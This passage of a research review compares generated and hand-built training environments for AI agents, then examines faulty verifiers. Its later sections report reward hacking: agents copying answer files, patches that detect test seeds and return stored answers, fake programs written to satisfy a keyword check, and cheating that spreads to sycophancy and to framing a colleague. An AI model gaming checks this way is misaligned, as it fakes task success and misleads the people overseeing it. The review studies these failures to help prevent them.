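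Individual scores varied widely around these averages. Of the 40 in unfamiliar environments, 28 rose and 12 fell. Training on SearchQA produced the largest gain, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Both environments involve searching, and the trained agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI hurt performance in other environments the most. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list.

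Transfer to harder tasks in the same environment was much stronger, and the order of training affected scores. The larger model scored 64.0 on hard TextCraft tasks after training on easy tasks and then hard ones, compared with 52.3 after training on a mixture.

Training in one environment after another caused little forgetting. An agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed. The order of training mattered more in environments the agent hadn't trained in. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order.

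Xi and colleagues also trained agents in all five environments, either in sequence or mixed together, with similar results. This left no unfamiliar environment for testing, so the experiment shows how well an agent can learn several environments but not how well it would transfer to a new one.

### An expert-built company

A richer hand-built environment might transfer better. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe one built by their employer, the data company Surge AI. It simulates the support desk of a fictional computer parts shop, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and warranties. Experts wrote the tasks and the criteria that a language model uses to judge each answer.

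The environment imitates some of the awkwardness of real company software. For example, a search returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for all of a product's November orders, it received ten, going back only to 18 November, and treated the list as complete.

They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, in a single pass through 1,000 tasks. Its success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on benchmarks outside the shop:

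| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| BFCL Simple (one tool call) | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The τ²-Bench test resembles the training, since it also involves customer service for a shop. Toolathlon differs much more from the training, with tasks such as managing servers and grading coursework. Its result is also the most reliable. The researchers ran its 108 tasks three times with each model, and the number solved every time rose from 10 to 19. The BFCL scores are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit tests of 200 problems. If so, the 4.5-point gain is nine more problems solved.

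Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the environment's quality, diversity and realism. But they didn't compare it with training on generated tasks or a simplified version of the shop, which they leave to future work. SPADE and Agent-World also raised τ²-Bench scores using generated environments. Their gains were somewhat smaller, but they used much smaller models and didn't always test on the same parts of the benchmark. Corecraft therefore shows that training in one carefully built environment can transfer, but not that it transfers better than training in a generated one.

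### Equal numbers of environments

Huang and colleagues compared 300 environments from each of three sources: original software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, versions of those tasks reshaped by EnvHarness, and tasks generated by SWE-smith. Practice in each set of environments yielded 15 pieces of written advice. The same frozen model solved 47.7% of new SWE-bench Verified tasks without advice, 50.4% with advice from the generated tasks, 52.1% with advice from the original tasks and 54.8% with advice from the reshaped tasks.

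This experiment has no error bars, but the researchers' main experiments do. The table shows average success over three runs, with standard deviations. The generated environments came from GenEnv for ALFWorld, VeriEnv (which recreates websites) for WebArena, and SWE-smith for SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | Original | Generated | Reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.4 ± 3.4 | 62.6 ± 1.9 | 68.3 ± 1.3 |
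| WebArena | 38.5 ± 3.1 | 39.6 ± 1.4 | 41.6 ± 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.9 ± 2.6 | 50.1 ± 1.7 | 52.6 ± 2.7 |

Generated and original environments were nearly tied in all three domains, so the generated tasks may have ranked last at 300 environments by chance. The advantage of reshaping is clear in ALFWorld, but on SWE-bench Verified it is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, about 2.2 points.

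The three sources differed in other ways besides who or what made the environments. EnvHarness designed each batch of 50 around the agent's remaining weaknesses, while the other two sources supplied batches without regard to the agent. Reshaping also requires extra practice attempts, so the sources used different amounts of computing for the same number of environments. The test tasks came from the same benchmark as the original tasks, which may have favoured the original and reshaped environments over SWE-smith. The experiment also tested written advice rather than trained weights, and reshaping had shown no advantage for trained weights in unseen ALFWorld settings.

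### Synthetic code problems against real ones

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, did train weights, although on single-answer puzzles and not on agent tasks. One model learned from 25,000 real problems from programming contests. Another learned from 20,000 problems written by a language model, divided equally among four types:

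- writing a program that fits a description and examples
- finding an input that produces a given output
- predicting a program's output
- finding an input that makes a test fail

The model trained on synthetic problems did better than the other model on two mathematics benchmarks, which neither had trained for. On new programming problems, it was about as likely as the other model to succeed in one attempt, and more likely to succeed at least once in ten. The result held for two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

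The advantage seems to come more from the variety of problem types than from the use of synthetic data. Sancaktar and colleagues trained another model on 20,000 synthetic problems of only the first type. It did worse in mathematics than the model trained on all four types, and its gains in programming were mostly on easy problems. It would be fairer to compare the four synthetic types with several types of real problems, but all the real problems came from contests.

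Difficulty is another possible explanation, because the researchers matched their synthetic datasets to one another in difficulty but not to the contest problems. They repeated most of their experiments with two or three random seeds and present this comparison as training curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

Developers can also combine real and synthetic problems. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones gave better results on most of the programming tests than using 81,000 real problems, without increasing the training budget. In software engineering, *SWE-Lego* (2026) found that adding synthetic bugs to real tasks helped models that learned by imitation. The real tasks required changes to more files and more lines of code, while the synthetic ones were cheaper to produce in quantity. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language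 Models* (2025) points out that an inserted bug is defined by a change to the code rather than by a user-reported problem.

### Fictional people against Wikipedia

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test with agents. Its agents answer questions by searching a collection of articles. To build a fictional world, a program invents 1,000 people, links them by family and friendship, and fills in a template article about each. It then writes questions with up to seven links, such as who is "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice", and computes the answers. People wrote the program's rules, and it uses no language model, so additional questions cost almost nothing.

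The researchers trained four small language models on about 55,000 of these questions, and trained separate copies on 55,000 human-written questions about Wikipedia articles from 2018. The rest of the training recipe was the same, and they ran each condition twice. The table shows one run of Qwen2.5-3B. The scores measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and have standard errors of one to two points.

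| Test | Before training | Real questions | Fictional questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 65.9 | 61.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 | 62.5 | 56.0 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 | 37.6 | 35.9 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 9.9 | 25.1 | 34.8 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 | 21.3 | 27.6 |

Training on real questions scored higher on the first three tests, averaging 56.7 against 52.2 over both runs. Those tests draw on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia as the real training questions. Kabra and colleagues conclude that training on fictional worlds transfers better to the other three tests, which use newer material. For this model, it did so on two of them, and the two kinds of training were about equal on the third, SynthWorlds with real names.

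The agent had also trained in a world of invented people, which makes its large win on invented names less surprising. FRAMES is stronger evidence, since it uses real Wikipedia articles from 2023. But its questions require chains of up to 15 steps, and the fictional training questions had longer chains than most of the real ones. The agent may have benefited from practising longer chains, and a developer could also write questions with longer chains about real articles.

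The two SynthWorlds tests use the same questions with different names, so the gap between an agent's scores on them shows how much it relies on facts it remembers. The gap was 8 points before training, 11 after training on questions about the real world, and zero after training on questions about fictional worlds. This suggests that training in invented worlds teaches an agent to look things up, because it can't answer from memory.

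The pattern depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini still did better with real data on the newer tests, though by a smaller margin. They did so even though a couple of their training runs on real data broke down about halfway, and the researchers had to use an earlier version of the model.

More complicated fictional questions did not help either. When the questions included extra conditions such as "whose hobby is reading", agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, because a rare hobby was often enough to find the right article. The agents stopped breaking questions into steps, and transfer got worse.

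### One computer, many tasks

A developer could use one general environment and vary the tasks, instead of building many environments by hand or automatically. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this with LLM-in-Sandbox in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. The environment is an isolated Linux computer where the agent can run commands, edit files and install software. All tasks share one 1.1 GB disk image, whereas an earlier collection of software tasks needed up to 6 TB.

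In the training tasks, the agent answers questions about documents such as encyclopedia articles, stories and news. The system stores them as files, often among irrelevant ones, so the agent has to find what it needs. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these tasks and tested it on other subjects in the same sandbox. The table compares training data for this model. *Six-subject average* covers mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and following instructions.

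| Training | Mathematics | Six-subject average | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 26.1 | 11.2 |
| General questions, no sandbox | 33.1 | 28.4 | 12.8 |
| General questions, documents in the prompt | 37.7 | 31.4 | 16.2 |
| General questions, documents in files | 53.3 | 36.1 | 12.8 |
| Mathematics problems | 51.0 | 34.1 | 15.2 |
| Software tasks | 36.5 | 26.3 | 17.4 |

The last four rows used the same environment, yet their averages varied by almost ten points depending on the choice of tasks and even where the documents were stored. Training on software tasks helped with software but barely changed the average for other subjects.

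Much of the improvement came from learning to use the sandbox at all. Before training, the model scored 46.0 in mathematics without the sandbox and only 32.5 with it, so its final score of 53.3 is about seven points above what it originally scored without the sandbox. Cheng and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model that was already good at using the sandbox. Its average across six subjects rose from 34.5 to 36.7, almost entirely because of a 12-point gain on long documents.

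These results weaken the case for building a separate environment for every subject. If an agent will always work on a computer with files and a command line, a developer can vary the tasks and keep the environment the same. But the tests used the same sandbox as the training, so they measure transfer to new tasks and not to new rules, such as those of an unfamiliar booking system or a tool that behaves unexpectedly. The researchers also did not train a model in many different environments for comparison.

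### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison would give generated and hand-built environments the same chance to help. It would need to meet five conditions:

- *Equal compute.* The budget should include generating, filtering and reshaping environments as well as training. The training method should also be the same. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) compares models that learned by imitation from a very large dataset with rivals that combined imitation and reinforcement learning on smaller ones, so the scores can't show which environments were better.
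- *Equal task count.* Researchers should match the number of tasks, not just of environments, and report both. In the Envs-FORGE experiments, Wu and colleagues had each method continue until exactly 100 tasks passed verification, which took about 200 drafts. All their methods generated tasks automatically, but the same rule would work for hand-built ones.
- *Equal verifier quality.* Reviewers should check a sample from each source for scoring errors. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents trained in verified web environments beat agents trained in unverified ones by 6 to 17 points on three outside benchmarks. The winning method may also have used richer rewards, but the difference is larger than most of the gaps between generated and hand-built sources.
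- *Matched difficulty.* The same untrained agent should have a similar spread of success rates in both sets. Otherwise, as the GRPO calculations show, one set may simply contain more tasks from which the agent can learn. Li and colleagues note that many synthetic environments are simplified versions of real problems.
- *Sealed tests at stated distances.* Researchers should choose the tests before training and hide them from whoever builds the environments. The tests should include new instances, changed rules and different domains. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports that training on imitations of four websites improved performance on the live versions. This shows that the imitations were realistic enough to be useful, but not that the agent could handle a website nobody had copied.

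No study here meets all five conditions. A dash in the table means the condition doesn't apply because the study did not train agents on both generated and hand-built environments.

| Study | Compute | Task count | Verifier | Difficulty | Sealed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Partly: other public environments |
| Mehta and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Partly: public benchmarks |
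| Huang and colleagues, 300 environments | No | Yes | Partly | No | No: same benchmark |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | Training only | Nearly | Partly | No | Partly: mathematics |
| Kabra and colleagues | Training only | Yes | Partly | No | Partly: newer articles |
| Cheng and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Partly: other subjects, same sandbox |

The three direct comparisons used similar automatic checks for generated and hand-built environments, but did not compare how often those checks were wrong. None matched the two sets for difficulty. This may be the easiest problem to fix, because it only requires running an untrained agent on both sets and discarding tasks until the success rates match.

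A fair test would also need more runs. On SWE-bench Verified, reshaped environments led the originals by 2.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs was about 2.6. If both figures are typical, a lead of that size would exceed the usual 95% margin of error only with around eight runs per source. Huang and colleagues ran three, and Kabra and colleagues ran two.

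## How do faulty environments and scoring spoil training?

Every comparison of training environments relies on the verifier recording a success only when the agent has succeeded. But verifiers sometimes accept wrong work (a false positive) or reject correct work (a false negative), and the environment itself can be broken. These faults can do lasting harm because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward.

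### Six kinds of fault

Yao and colleagues published examples of faults they found while filtering TMax, a collection of command-line environments. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which brings together existing agent benchmarks, describes other faults that human reviewers caught.

- *Instructions that don't match the verifier.* A TMax task told the agent to make a web server listen on 127.0.0.1:8080. The agent wrote exactly that in the settings file, but the verifier searched for "listen 8080" and failed it.
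- *Broken software.* In four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, grading starts only after a simulated event. The software that connected the benchmark to Harbor never advanced the simulation, so every agent failed.
- *Unsolvable tasks.* Another TMax task required a program that behaves like a supplied reference program, but the set-up never created the reference program.
- *Verifiers that accept wrong work.* An agent had to recover scrolling text from a video. Its own reconstruction had a similarity score of 0.37, well below the required 0.85. It had also found a readable file containing the answer, so it copied that and earned full reward.
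- *Verifiers that reject right work.* *Veritas* (2026) audited 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which uses a language model as judge. In 47 of them, the judge rejected a correct answer that was merely worded differently.
- *Near-duplicates.* Fan and colleagues had a language model change one step of a task at a time over 15 generations. It could keep editing the same step and partly return to an earlier version, which adds environments without adding much variety.

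These faults are common in public collections. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the filtering, and it rated 35.8% of TMax environments as sound, compared with 10.1% of TermiGen and 3.3% of TerminalTraj. In all three collections, the most common fault was a verifier that accepts wrong work. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed 120 of the TMax environments without seeing GPT-5.4's ratings. Neither model ran the environments. Claude's ratings matched GPT-5.4's for 94 of the 105 environments rated faulty, but for only 6 of the 15 rated sound, so the 35.8% figure may be too high.

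Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran the code and audited 873 attempts that had passed their tests in SWE-smith's generated bug-fixing tasks. The attempts came from a set that developers had used to train an agent. A language model compared each patch's behaviour with that of the correct fix and judged 6.9% of the patches wrong. One wrong patch checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned stored answers.

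### When a shortcut pays better than honest work

A verifier can teach the wrong behaviour even if it is right most of the time. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time when it works honestly, and passes the verifier 30% of the time when it takes a shortcut that never completes the task. The table shows what happens as the agent uses the shortcut more often.

| Share of attempts using the shortcut | Success recorded by the verifier | Real success |
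|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% |

When attempts are split evenly between honest ones and shortcuts, rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Under GRPO, honest attempts therefore get an average advantage of about −0.12 and shortcuts about +0.12. Honest attempts that succeed still get a positive advantage, but the failed ones outweigh them. Training pushes the agent towards the shortcut, so the recorded score rises while real success falls to zero.

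If the agent succeeded 60% of the time by doing the task properly, the same flaw would do little damage, because the shortcut would earn less reward than proper work. Shortcuts therefore have the greatest advantage on tasks that are hard for the agent, and false negatives increase that advantage. If the verifier rejects half of all correct work, an agent that does the task properly 40% of the time is also rewarded only 20% of the time.

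### Random errors and errors an agent can learn to trigger

If errors are random, the agent can't learn to cause them. Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7, so the reward still favours right answers, but less strongly. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so a positive J does not guarantee that training will succeed.

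In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a verifier for sums with decimals. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as usual. When it accepted answers that were merely close, progress stalled. By about step 50, nearly every attempt earned the reward, so the rewards differed too little between attempts for the models to learn much from them.

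The worst result came from a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Models began writing fake programs with made-up output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because a model can include that word and still do the calculation. Models didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gave too little advantage over ordinary answers.

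Errors in real test suites can be much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 programming problems. One copy had to pass the original tests, about three per problem, and the other had to pass a different set of about 100 per problem. The original tests inflated the first copy's reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the false passes were genuinely wrong programs. Yet on new problems the two copies differed by only 0.20 points, and Zhang's analysis put the likely maximum difference at 0.75. The wrong programs were varied, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, so there was no single trick to learn. The experiment used small models, 400 training steps and problems with a single answer.

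Gupta and Joshi found no study of how verifier errors affect training on agent tasks. Yao and colleagues come close to one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their 3,500 filtered environments, and its average score on four command-line benchmarks rose from 12.5 to 19.4. Training instead on 3,500 random environments from TMax raised it to 17.7. That is three-quarters of the gain, even though most of TMax is faulty. The filter also removed very hard tasks, so better scoring may explain only part of the difference.

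In another of their experiments, which used TermiGen's environments, the agent earned partial reward for passing some of the tests. Its scores rose in training and on similar tasks but fell on outside benchmarks, because it had learned to pass a few tests and stop. An agent that had first imitated a wider range of recorded attempts improved on those benchmarks under the same reward.

### Does the habit of cheating spread?

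Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that reward cheating. They tested it on new problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On problems adapted from LiveCodeBench, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on larger software tasks and on a set of single-answer tasks with exploitable scoring.

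The researchers also trained models to follow written rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. These models still learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when later training continued to reward them for following the rules. But they cheated less than the original model on the single-answer tasks, which least resembled the training.

In other experiments, cheating spread further. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating learned in a simple test environment carried over to HumanEval, a standard programming test, and at lower rates to harder LeetCode problems. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to exploit the scoring of code, and its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of exploiting code scoring from 4.2% to 28.3%.

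The habit of cheating can also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with scoring. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and instructions that hinted at the loopholes. Models that learned to cheat behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one in which an AI trading assistant could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained in a copy of the environment without the loopholes showed no such change.

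Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that environment largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Training it beforehand on about 56,000 documents with a similar message made the wider misbehaviour worse. These experiments made cheating unusually easy or rewarding, so they show what can happen after an agent learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary faulty environments teach agents to do so.

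### From 47,678 environments to 127

Fan and colleagues collected 47,678 public command-line environments and kept 127 as starting points for harder versions. Each one kept had to meet written quality criteria and include a reference solution that passed the environment's verifier. It also had to be hard enough that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in at most four of eight attempts and took at least 30 turns on average.

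The 99.7% rejection rate doesn't measure how many environments were faulty, because a flawless environment that Opus 5 solved five times out of eight would also have been rejected. The researchers don't report how many environments failed each condition. Requiring difficulty can even favour some faulty environments, because a verifier that rejects half of all correct work makes an easy task look hard.

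Strict filtering can also reduce variety. Fan and colleagues needed 500 environments, so at least 373 had to come from their own generator, which may introduce its own biases. The lost variety may matter little for command-line work, since Yao and colleagues got most of the benefit of training on eight domains by training on two, but that result doesn't cover agents that will do other kinds of work.

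Repairing faulty environments preserves more variety than discarding them. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, verifying and repairing generated websites cut the share of tasks wrongly marked as solvable from 12.4% to 2.3%, according to an independent audit.

### Five checks and what they miss

Developers can combine several checks, usually starting with the cheapest:

1. *A reference solution must pass.* The pipeline runs a known solution and rejects the environment if the verifier fails it. This exposes broken software and missing files. It misses verifiers that accept only the reference's way of doing the job. A reference containing "listen 8080" would have passed in the web-server task.
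2. *An empty solution must fail.* This catches a verifier that accepts everything, but not one that accepts unfinished work. *Veritas* tested 106 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks, by removing one piece from each correct solution. In 36 tasks, the incomplete solution still got full marks.
3. *A capable agent attempts the task several times.* If every attempt fails for the same reason, the task is probably broken. But a success may be a shortcut, and a failure may only mean that the task is hard. Yao and colleagues' rule of removing tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice would discard a sound task with a 30% success rate 49% of the time.
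4. *An agent tries to cheat.* Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three strong models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, and confirmed that cheating worked on 22%. Their system then repairs the verifier, and keeps a repair only if earlier honest solutions still pass and a fresh agent can still solve the task. This check misses any flaw that the attacker doesn't find. In Rajan's audit of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 got wrong patches past the tests in 22.4% of tasks, and the stronger Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8%.
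5. *People review the result.* Reviewers can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, and Fan and colleagues turned the problems their reviewers found into new automatic criteria. But human review is slow and still misses flaws. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Simple attacks afterwards still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. At the same pace, reviewing 47,678 environments would take about 26,000 hours.

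Language models can help check tasks for faults. An automated audit in *Gym-Anything* (2026), which turns existing software into agent environments, found that one task's instructions gave the correct answer, "19", as an example answer.

Having models write the repairs is riskier. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct patch. Running each new test on the correct patch catches this mistake, but the test may still reject other correct patches.

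### Reusing verifiers that people wrote

Huang and colleagues argue that much of this work is avoidable. Developers who generate verifiers have to produce more environments than they need and filter out many of them, and they still can't be sure that the rest are correct. EnvHarness keeps the original, human-written verifier, so it adds no new scoring code that could contain errors.

However, the verifier's existing faults remain. One of the benchmarks that Huang and colleagues reshaped was SWE-bench Verified, where Sonnet 5.5 got wrong patches past the tests in more than half of the tasks Rajan sampled. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from that benchmark, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Those tasks were not a random sample, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

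Reshaping an environment can also make an existing flaw in its verifier matter more. Suppose the verifier accepts a shortcut 30% of the time, but honest work succeeds 60% of the time, so the agent has little reason to cheat. If a change to the environment lowers honest success to 20%, the shortcut becomes the better choice, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Developers who make environments harder therefore need to repeat the cheating test on the new version, even when they trust the original scoring.
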